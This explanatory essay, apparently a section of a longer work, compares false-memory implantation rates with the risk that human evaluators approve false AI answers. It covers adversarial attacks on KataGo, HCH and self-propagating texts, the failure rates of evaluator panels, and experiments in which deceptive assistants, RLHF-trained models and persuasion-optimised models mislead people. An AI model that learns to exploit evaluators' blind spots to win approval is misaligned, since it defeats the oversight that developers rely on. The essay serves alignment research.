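In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), researchers at the non-profit FAR.AI made a similar point about helper models, which developers use to train or check a main AI system. One example is a model trained to predict human ratings. If the helper supplies the training signal, training also rewards the main system for exploiting the helper's mistakes. The adversary may simply be stochastic gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters in small steps. The researchers thought that corrections from people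 would help, but that the main system might find flaws faster than people could correct them, or might learn to trick them too.

Developers could search a system's reasoning for plans to deceive, but they would miss cases where the system misleads people without planning to. A system might reason about bridge foundations in a way that happens to produce explanations people trust too much. Training would then reinforce that reasoning because of the high ratings it gets, even if the system never considers the evaluator.

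An average can also hide weaknesses that turn up only when someone searches for them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes a program that researchers trained to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human player. Their program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo, though they trained it with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. An implantation rate resembles KataGo's record against ordinary opponents, since it reflects how people respond to a story that a psychologist found reasonable. The FAR.AI researchers suggest that people may have similar weaknesses that are harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and brains are hard to inspect. A company that collects reactions from its users all day would avoid much of that expense.

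### The rates as a poor guide

On the poor-guide reading, implantation studies don't give a lower bound, because a lower bound has to measure the same thing under less favourable conditions. The studies measure whether people come to report an event from their own childhood, while an evaluator has to decide whether a text is correct while looking at it.

The studies also depend on conditions that an optimizer usually lacks. The story seems to come from a parent who was there, and the participant has no way to check it and expects to have forgotten most of being five. Participants then build much of the memory themselves by imagining the scene for a week or two. The effects are much smaller without the parent's apparent testimony, as in the imagination experiments that Brewin and Andrews reviewed.

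The rates are also unstable. The same Irish transcripts produced a rate of 35% or 4%, depending on who analysed them and which coding scheme they used, so the rates are a weak lower bound.

Another argument against the floor reading is that training on ratings selects for approval, and evaluators approve of true answers too. In an implantation study the suggested event is always false, so every success is a false memory or a false belief. If evaluators can usually tell a right answer from a wrong one, the selection that worries people who hold the floor reading will make the system more accurate.

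The comparison with Go also has limits. Researchers could play many games against KataGo while it stayed the same. Human evaluators, however, talk to each other and may learn to recognize a misleading style, and developers can change the evaluators' instructions.

The poor-guide reading is correct that the rates aren't literally a floor. Evaluators who run the tests themselves might accept a false report of the results far less than 4% of the time. But the rates could also understate the risk, so the differences between the two settings are reassuring only if there is evidence that they lower it.

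### How an evaluator's situation differs from a participant's

| | Participant in an implantation study | Human evaluator | Effect on the evaluator's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the claim | Apparently a parent or other relative | An AI system known to make mistakes | Lower, but less so if the system is usually right |
| Time | Two or three interviews over a few weeks | Often minutes for each answer | Lower for false memories, higher for beliefs that nobody checks |
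| Chance to check | Almost none | Can reread the answer, and sometimes the original record | Much lower if the evaluator uses the record |
| Kind of claim | An event in the person's own life | Usually a fact about something else, such as a test result | Higher, because the evaluator has no memory to compare it with |

Distrust of the source probably protects evaluators less than one would hope. Telling people that an AI system had written a misleading text, or teaching them to distrust AI in general, made little difference in the experiments described earlier. Trust also grows with experience. An evaluator who has found 98 reports in a row to be correct has good reason to spend less time on the next one, and will then be less likely to notice if it is wrong.

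False memories take time to form. In Hyman's experiments, nobody remembered the invented event at the first interview, so a study that stopped there would have reported a rate of 0%. False beliefs can form much faster. In the ALT key experiment, 28% of the students came to believe within minutes that they had crashed the computer. An evaluator in a hurry is therefore unlikely to develop a rich false memory, but is at considerable risk of accepting a statement that a slower reader would have looked up.

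The ability to check is the largest difference in the evaluator's favour. People who hold the poor-guide reading often point out that the evaluator has the answer at hand, but an answer seldom contains the evidence for its own claims. An evaluator who rereads a report may find that its second page contradicts its first, but to find out whether the tests passed, they have to open the test output. Even then they can be misled, as Møller and Pierri's experiment with video showed.

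The kind of claim, however, gives an evaluator less reason for doubt than the participants had. A participant who doesn't remember getting lost has at least a weak reason to doubt the story. That reason is weaker for events at an age nobody expects to remember, which may be why Strange and her co-authors had more success planting a memory of a balloon ride at age two than at age ten. An evaluator who has never seen the code is in the same position as someone told about an event at age two, or a worse one. They don't expect to remember anything about the code, so their lack of memory is no evidence against the report.

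The laboratory rates are probably too high for an evaluator who has the record and the time to use it, but they may well be too low for one who has neither and trusts the system because of its past performance. An underestimate is particularly likely if one uses only the false memory rate, which leaves out people who believed the suggested event happened but didn't remember it.

### Rare texts and self-reinforcing ones

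HCH, Christiano's idealized scheme in which Hugh consults copies of himself, is a useful case for comparing the readings because every reader in it is human and nobody starts out trying to deceive. With enough copies, they would together explore far more ideas than any person ever has, and one of them might read something that changes his goals. He might then write replies meant to steer the copy who consulted him.

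The text that did this might be an ideological argument, or a credible threat against Hugh or people he cares about. It might even be apparent nonsense that affects a reader somewhat as flashing lights affect a person with epilepsy. Some political manifestos have led readers to abandon their goals for new ones, so texts with this effect exist for some people. A careful researcher who expects such arguments should be harder to convert.

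One defence of HCH appeals to history. In thousands of years of thinking and writing, people have produced few texts that can reverse a thoughtful reader's goals. The defence concludes that human thought must be an inefficient way of finding such texts, so a scheme built out of human thought should seldom come across one. The same conclusion doesn't follow for a computer search through possible texts, which could reach ideas no person would have had.

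A defender would therefore forbid Hugh to run open-ended searches of that kind and let him decline to answer questions on dangerous subjects. Another possible safeguard is to limit the length of messages between copies. Christiano estimates that the length certain to be safe is only about six common words. Extra copies could also read each copy's work for signs that his goals had changed, which would roughly double the resources needed.

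The historical argument is a decent reason to think that people seldom stumble on such texts. But the writers it relies on could not test thousands of drafts on the same reader, so we can't infer from it how many a search would find. Hugh's own restraint also doesn't protect against a search that someone else runs. An AI system outside the scheme could look for a message that seems harmless until Hugh's copies start working on it. In max-HCH the search is part of the scheme, since a learning algorithm looks for the output that Hugh will rate highest. Keeping messages short may help less than it seems to, because each one only has to prompt the question that leads to the next.

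The argument also concerns changes to a reader's goals, but an evaluator can make a mistake just by accepting one false sentence. Many texts can get a careful reader to do that, though few can change a careful reader's goals.

Others who have examined HCH think rare texts are the wrong thing to worry about. If nobody is searching for a text that would brainwash Hugh, he will probably never see one. A strange string that compelled him to pass it on would die out quickly, because a copy who altered it slightly would break it. A pattern can last only if readers who receive a slightly altered version tend to write something closer to the original. Such patterns are likely to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human nature. They could include a way of framing a problem, a sad mood, a very good joke, or an apparent solution that seems too important not to share. They can make Hugh's answers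 worse even if nobody intends harm.

The implantation studies fit this account better than they fit the idea of rare texts. The suggestions that took hold were ordinary stories about shops, weddings and school pranks, and participants added familiar details that made them more like normal memories. But the researchers didn't pass stories from one reader to the next, so we can't tell from these studies whether the stories would survive a long chain of copies.

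A defender of HCH can reply that ordinary science depends on the same human minds, so unaided researchers would probably fall into the same patterns. This reply is weaker when every mind is a copy of one person and the copies communicate only through brief messages, because nobody thinks differently enough to break the pattern. Replacing Hugh with a group of people who have software and outside advisers would reduce this problem. Some critics doubt that these patterns are the main danger, because an enormous bureaucracy may simply work badly.

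In practice, developers would approximate HCH by training a model to imitate a person who can consult earlier versions of the model. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates the risk of exploitation as medium for this method and high for training on a learned model of human ratings. These risk levels are the researchers' subjective judgments, but the difference makes sense because imitation training rewards a system for doing what the person would do, which gives it little incentive to exploit anyone's mistakes. The researchers also warn that a bad reply in one part of the tree of questions could "infect" the rest.

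### Panels and trees of readers

The likelihood of a bad reply depends on how many people read the material and how their verdicts combine. The figures below are illustrations that treat rates from memory studies as the chance that an evaluator accepts a false statement. The real chance could be higher or lower, for several reasons given in the comparison of the two settings.

Suppose each of five evaluators has the same chance *p* of accepting a false statement, and they judge independently. The chance that at least three accept it is 10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵. The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five accept it. In a tree of 50 readers, the chance that at least one accepts a false statement is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵⁰.

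| Rate for one reader | Where the rate comes from | Most of a panel of five | At least one of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Andrews and Brewin's reanalysis of the Irish transcripts | 0.06% | 87% |
| 14% | What the Irish participants said themselves | 2% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | The mega-analysis of eight studies | 16% | over 99.9% |
| 46% | Its three studies with the most effective combination of techniques | 43% | over 99.9% |
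| 66% | Irish participants who remembered the event or believed in it | 78% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote greatly reduces errors when each reader is seldom wrong, but barely reduces them when each is wrong nearly half the time. If each is wrong more than half the time, the panel does worse than a single reader. The dispute over whether the rate is 4% or 30% therefore matters more for a panel than for one evaluator, because the resulting error rates differ by a factor of about eight for one person and about 270 for the panel.

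Despite the 87%, one mistaken reader in a tree doesn't necessarily make the final answer wrong. Suppose Hugh consults seven copies and each of them consults six more, which makes 50 readers. If each has a 4% chance of accepting something false in their own reading, an average of two will do so. To reach the final answer, a false reply from the bottom must get past two more readers, and one from the middle must get past Hugh. If each reader notices half of the false replies that reach them, an average of 0.6 false statements end up in the final answer. If each notices nine out of ten, the average is 0.085, and nearly half of that comes from mistakes in Hugh's own reading.

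A self-reinforcing idea is different because whoever accepts it passes it on. Suppose each convinced copy puts it in questions to six others. At a 4% rate, each convinces 0.24 more on average and the idea dies out, while at 30% each convinces 1.8 more and the idea convinces more copies at each step. The idea grows only if the rate is above one in six, or about 17%, which lies between the rates that the two camps of psychologists defend.

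### Why a shared message changes the figures

All these calculations assume that readers make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful when they read the same message. In an extreme case, 30% of false messages convince everyone and the other 70% convince nobody. Each evaluator still has a 30% chance of accepting a false message, but the chance that most of the panel accepts it rises from 16% to 30%. If each evaluator's rate is 4%, the panel's chance of failure rises more than 60-fold, from 0.06% to 4%.

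The panel fails less often when messages differ less in how many readers they convince. If half of the messages convince 20% of readers and the other half convince 40%, the average is still 30%, and the panel fails 19% of the time. So a panel is still useful if messages differ only moderately, but it gives little protection against a few messages that nearly everyone believes.

The effect on the tree is the opposite. If all 50 readers see the same message and 4% of messages convince everyone, the chance that at least one reader accepts it falls from 87% to 4%. But in that 4% of cases, all 50 accept it, so none of them notices the error.

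Copies of one person come close to this extreme. A 4% rate means that four in a hundred people accepted the story. If Hugh is someone who would accept it, nearly all of his copies will probably accept it when they read it in similar circumstances, and consulting more of them won't help. Even if the low rate is correct for people in general, it is weak evidence about a scheme that relies on one person.

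### Choosing the best of many messages

The main concern of the floor reading is that an optimizer can choose among messages, which the calculations so far leave out. Suppose there are 100 versions of a message. On average they mislead 30% of readers, and their success rates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best version would mislead about 55% of readers.

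| Number of versions | Average success rate of the best one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 45% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 1,000 | 62% |

The first few choices bring most of the gain. Raising the chance that one evaluator accepts the false statement from 30% to 55% also raises the chance that most of a panel of five accepts it from 16% to 59%, even if the five judge independently.

The spread of 10 points is assumed, but the mega-analysis makes it plausible. Stories with personal details produced false memories about 16 points more often than stories without them, and instructions to imagine the event made a difference of about 18 points. If two equally common kinds of message had rates that far apart, the standard deviation would be eight or nine points. The studies also differed in other ways, though, so some of that spread may have had nothing to do with the suggestions. With a spread of 5 points,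 the best of 100 messages would reach about 43%. With an average of 4% and a spread of 2 points, the best would reach only 9%. Selection would then more than double the critics' figure but leave it far below the proponents'.

The calculation also assumes that the optimizer can measure how well each version works. If 20 people read each version, chance alone would make the measured rates vary by about 10 points, as much as the versions really differ. The version that looked best would appear to mislead about 65% of readers but would really mislead about 48%. With only one reader for each version, picking one that worked would raise the rate from 30% to just 33%. For example, if half of the versions succeed 20% of the time and half succeed 40% of the time, a version that has just succeeded is twice as likely to be from the better half, so its expected success rate is a third. In training, these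 small gains can build up over many rounds if the system learns what the successful versions have in common.

A more basic difficulty is that ratings measure approval, and a developer who collects them doesn't know which approvals were mistakes. If the system can answer a question correctly and the evaluator can check the answer, the best-rated of 100 answers will usually be correct. The calculation then doesn't apply, and the poor-guide reading is closer to the truth. If the system can't answer correctly, every approval is a mistake, and choosing the best-rated answer means choosing the one that misleads the most people, even if no one knows it is false.

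## Experiments in which AI systems mislead people who judge answers

Several research groups have tested directly whether AI systems can get people to accept false answers. Their experiments bear on the two points where the floor reading and the poor-guide reading differ: whether people check a claim when they can, and how much a system gains from training on people's responses. The researchers measured the answers people gave, their verdicts on an AI system's work, or their agreement with political statements. They did not test memory, as the chatbot studies of the robbery video did, so the results are more relevant to false beliefs than to false memories.

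### When the source is one click away

In the video experiment mentioned earlier, Møller and colleagues gave people an assistant that answered honestly long enough to prove useful and then started giving false answers. The 917 participants, adults in Britain and the United States, answered 8,253 questions about YouTube videos. In each of three rounds they had three questions and three videos on one topic, such as the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, and exactly one video contained the answer to each question. Some participants had videos under a minute long, and others had videos of one to five minutes. They typed their answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

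The researchers randomly assigned people to get only the videos, the videos with an honest assistant, or the videos with an assistant that was honest for two rounds and deceptive in the third. Both assistants ran on a Google model that could process the videos. For the deceptive round, the researchers instructed the second assistant to give plausible wrong answers, and more than 90% of its answers were wrong. The researchers did not tell participants about the change.

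The researchers also recorded what participants played, and counted a segment as watched if a participant had played more than half of the part that contained the answer. The table gives the share of right answers for the longer videos.

| What participants had | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| Videos only | 86% | 50% |
| Videos and an honest assistant | 93% | 85% |
| Videos and an assistant giving false answers | 81% | about 20% |

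People who skipped the segment did far worse with the false assistant than with no assistant. Those who had watched it lost only about 5 points, or 9 with the short videos. Average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 with or without an assistant, so participants' ratings did not reflect how many of their answers were wrong.

People chose for themselves what to watch, so these results don't show that watching protected them. Those who played the video may have been more careful or known more about the topic, and so may have made fewer mistakes anyway. The assistant also changed who watched. People without an assistant watched the relevant segment for about 75% of their questions, while those with the false assistant watched it for about 55% with short videos and 40% with long ones. Those who kept watching when they had an easier option were probably the most diligent, so the loss of 5 to 9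 points may understate the effect of a false assistant on an ordinary viewer.

Some participants also watched because the assistant's answer looked odd. With short videos, people asked the assistant first and then checked the video for 7.9% of answers with the honest assistant and 15.7% with the false one. To measure the effect of watching itself, researchers would have to randomly assign who watches.

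Random assignment does support a conclusion about each group as a whole. For the long videos, 40% of the answers given with the false assistant came from people who had watched and 60% from people who had not. Together, about 45% of these answers were right, compared with over 70% for people who had only the videos. The false assistant therefore lowered the group's accuracy by at least 25 percentage points, partly by giving wrong answers and partly by giving people a reason not to watch.

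Of these experiments, this one is closest to the situation of an evaluator who has the original record. Access to the record did not help people who didn't open it, and many more people left it unopened when they had an assistant. But the participants were looking for answers and had not been asked to judge the assistant. An evaluator whose job is to find mistakes would presumably open the record more often.

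### When nobody reveals the right answer

The video experiment had no group whose assistant gave false answers from the start, so we can't tell how much the two honest rounds contributed to people's trust. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied an assistant's record to see how people adjust. Participants answered 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, each with two options, and then discussed five of them with a language model. The researchers told the model which option to argue for. In the first four conversations it argued for the correct option always, half the time or never, and the fifth showed how much people had come to rely on it.

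When the researchers revealed the right answer after each conversation, people went along with the always-right model 67% of the time and the always-wrong model 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they went along with the always-right model 38% of the time and the always-wrong model 48% of the time. People tended to rely heavily on the models from the first conversations, and relied on them less only when they saw evidence of mistakes. The honest rounds in the video experiment may therefore have been unnecessary.

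In one of the experiments, people trusted the language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time.

The questions were deliberately hard. Students who tried them beforehand got 47% right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little knowledge with which to judge a fluent argument. Jones and colleagues found that the true answer was easier to argue for only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Evaluators are therefore most at risk on questions they couldn't have answered alone. They also rarely get the kind of feedback that helped in this experiment, because someone would first have to find out which of their verdicts were wrong.

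An evaluator who can't check an answer could decline to give a verdict. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to decline. Across five experiments, 3,132 people faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

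In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, people who could consult the model got 10% of the questions right with an average confidence of 76, while people without it got 28% right with an average confidence of 30. Paying 10 cents for each right answer and deducting 10 cents for each wrong one raised the share of right answers to 17% with the model and 33% without it.

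The researchers in these experiments chose questions to make the model fail, so the figures don't measure how often AI advice misleads people in general. They do show that wrong advice replaces doubt as well as knowledge, since many participants without the model knew that they didn't know the answer. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this kind of deference "cognitive surrender". They secretly varied an AI system's accuracy, and Marcoccia and colleagues report that people who consulted it when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, even when the researchers paid for accuracy.

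### Training on approval

In all of these experiments, the researchers either told the model to argue for a false answer or chose questions it would get wrong. The floor reading concerns a system that becomes misleading without being asked to, because its training rewards approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for this in an early experiment with small models, reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings.

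The researchers trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write short programs, and compared each with its version before this training. The reward stood in for human approval. For the stories, it came from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. They tried a general one trained on the preferences of chatbot users and a specialized one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such questions. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests of each problem, because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests.

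Thirty-five experienced readers could see the story and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question was right. Ten computing students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers asked the judges how confident they were that the model was right, and counted anything above 50% as approval. This measured verdicts, much as a developer does when collecting ratings.

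Training barely changed how often the models were right. The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators approved, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. It also gives the share of all the evaluators' verdicts that were mistaken.

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All mistaken verdicts, before | All mistaken verdicts, after |
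|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specialized reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Approval of wrong answers rose by about 24 points on the stories and 18 on the programs. Evaluators spent at least as much time judging the trained model's answers, using their full three minutes on the stories both times and taking slightly longer on the programs. If five evaluators judged independently, the rise from 41% to 65% on the stories would increase the chance that most of them approve a wrong answer from about 33% to 77%.

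These evaluators had the source but only three minutes, too little time to read most of it. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, evaluators could look up a detail but not find out what the argument had left out. Someone who approves answers in a few minutes each is in much the same position, even if the full record is available.

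### Whether the training was realistic

Many people cited this experiment as evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading. In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that flaws in the setup had probably produced much of the effect. The code cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens, so in about 87% of cases the model didn't receive enough of the story to work out the answer. The reward models received none of the story. The story model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward models could favour an argument only for sounding good.

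They then repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. According to their full account on ICLR Blogposts, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with around 50% after the original training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text made a large difference.

The original researchers replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* that they had left the story out of the reward model's input to imitate human judges, who don't have time to check every answer against a long article. They added that many companies also cut long inputs because they can't afford the computing power.

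The conditions that produce the effect matter more than whether the experiment was realistic. Human evaluators did approve more wrong answers after the training, whatever the cause. Chandna and his co-authors didn't repeat that part of the experiment, and they retrained only one of the three setups. The code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there. The 24-point increase on the stories, however, came from a model that usually couldn't find the right answer and was trained on a signal that didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

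With the full stories, the model could earn approval by being right, and it became more accurate. Similarly, a model that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness improved and misled people far less often when it was wrong. Training on approval is therefore likely to improve answers that the system can get right and the reward process can check, and to make wrong answers more convincing elsewhere.

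Two later studies tested whether approval and quality diverge in a less artificial task. In a shopping experiment described in *RLHS* (2025), people bought products with the help of a model and then chose whether to keep or return them. Those who used a model trained on immediate feedback were slightly more satisfied at first, but their satisfaction then fell significantly. The researchers had also trained a model on feedback that took simulated later consequences into account. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top rating, while unverified claims and other misleading language became more frequent. That experiment didn't measure whether anyone believed the misleading parts.

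### How much choosing the most persuasive reply adds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the change with that of people who had no such conversation. The researchers measured opinions, many of which can't be true or false, so the results don't show how often people accepted a falsehood.

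The researchers trained models in two ways. The first taught models to imitate thousands of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which added only 0.26 points and could be due to chance. The second closely resembles the calculation about choosing the best of many messages. At each turn the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points for models with openly available weights. The smallest rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial model.

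For the leading commercial models, the same selection added only about 0.6 points. The researchers suspect that these models write similar replies each time, which leaves little to choose from. They think their figures are probably a minimum, because all the candidate replies came from the same instructions and different approaches would have offered more variety. The reward model also had to predict each reply's effect without first trying it on the person.

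Instructions had about as much effect as selection. Models told to give facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points on average, 27% more than the 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Using information about the person added less than one point. Larger models were also more persuasive, with a predicted gain of 1.6 points for ten times the computing power, but two versions of GPT-4o of the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed in training between the two versions.

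Accuracy usually fell when persuasiveness rose. The table shows accuracy as the share of claims that fact-checking software rated as accurate. Professional fact-checkers' ratings of a sample agreed well with the software's.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the best of at least 12 replies, open models | up 2.3 points | down 2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations, open models | no reliable change | up 4.9 points |
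| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of the older one | up 3.5 points | down 12.5 points |

When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to make information up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary by AISI, the British government institute that took part, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts when they try to supply many. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who is impressed by the number of factual claims in an answer will tend to reward answers that contain more false claims.

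A smaller experiment found nearly the opposite effect of training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 Americans read texts about ten political issues and measured their opinions before and after. Training a model on persuasive examples increased the change in opinion by 0.30 standard deviations, a small to moderate gain. Training it further to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03.

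The disagreement isn't surprising, because the two teams used different data and methods, and this one started from a small model that had already learned from conspiracy websites. Texts by GPT-4 also did no better than neutral texts in this experiment, although GPT-4 had persuaded people well in earlier studies, so reading a short text may have been too weak a treatment to reveal much. Neither study supports the idea that a little optimization makes a message irresistible, and neither ran the many rounds of training on real reactions that a company with millions of users could run.

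### Length and speed

AI systems out-persuade people partly because they write more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had time to prepare and could win cash prizes. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

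Coaching the debaters with the AI system that had beaten them didn't reliably improve their results. But when the researchers limited the system to about 51 words per reply and made it wait as long as a human would take to write each one, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. People talked with the limited system for as many turns as before, so it lost its lead because it could say less in each turn.

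An evaluator faces the same imbalance, since a system can add claims to a report much faster than anyone can look them up. The result gives some support to the proposal to limit the length of messages between Hugh's copies, and it suggests that developers could try limiting the length of the answers people judge. But a short answer may leave out evidence the evaluator needs. The experiment also measured opinions about policy, so we don't know whether a limit would make people approve fewer false answers.
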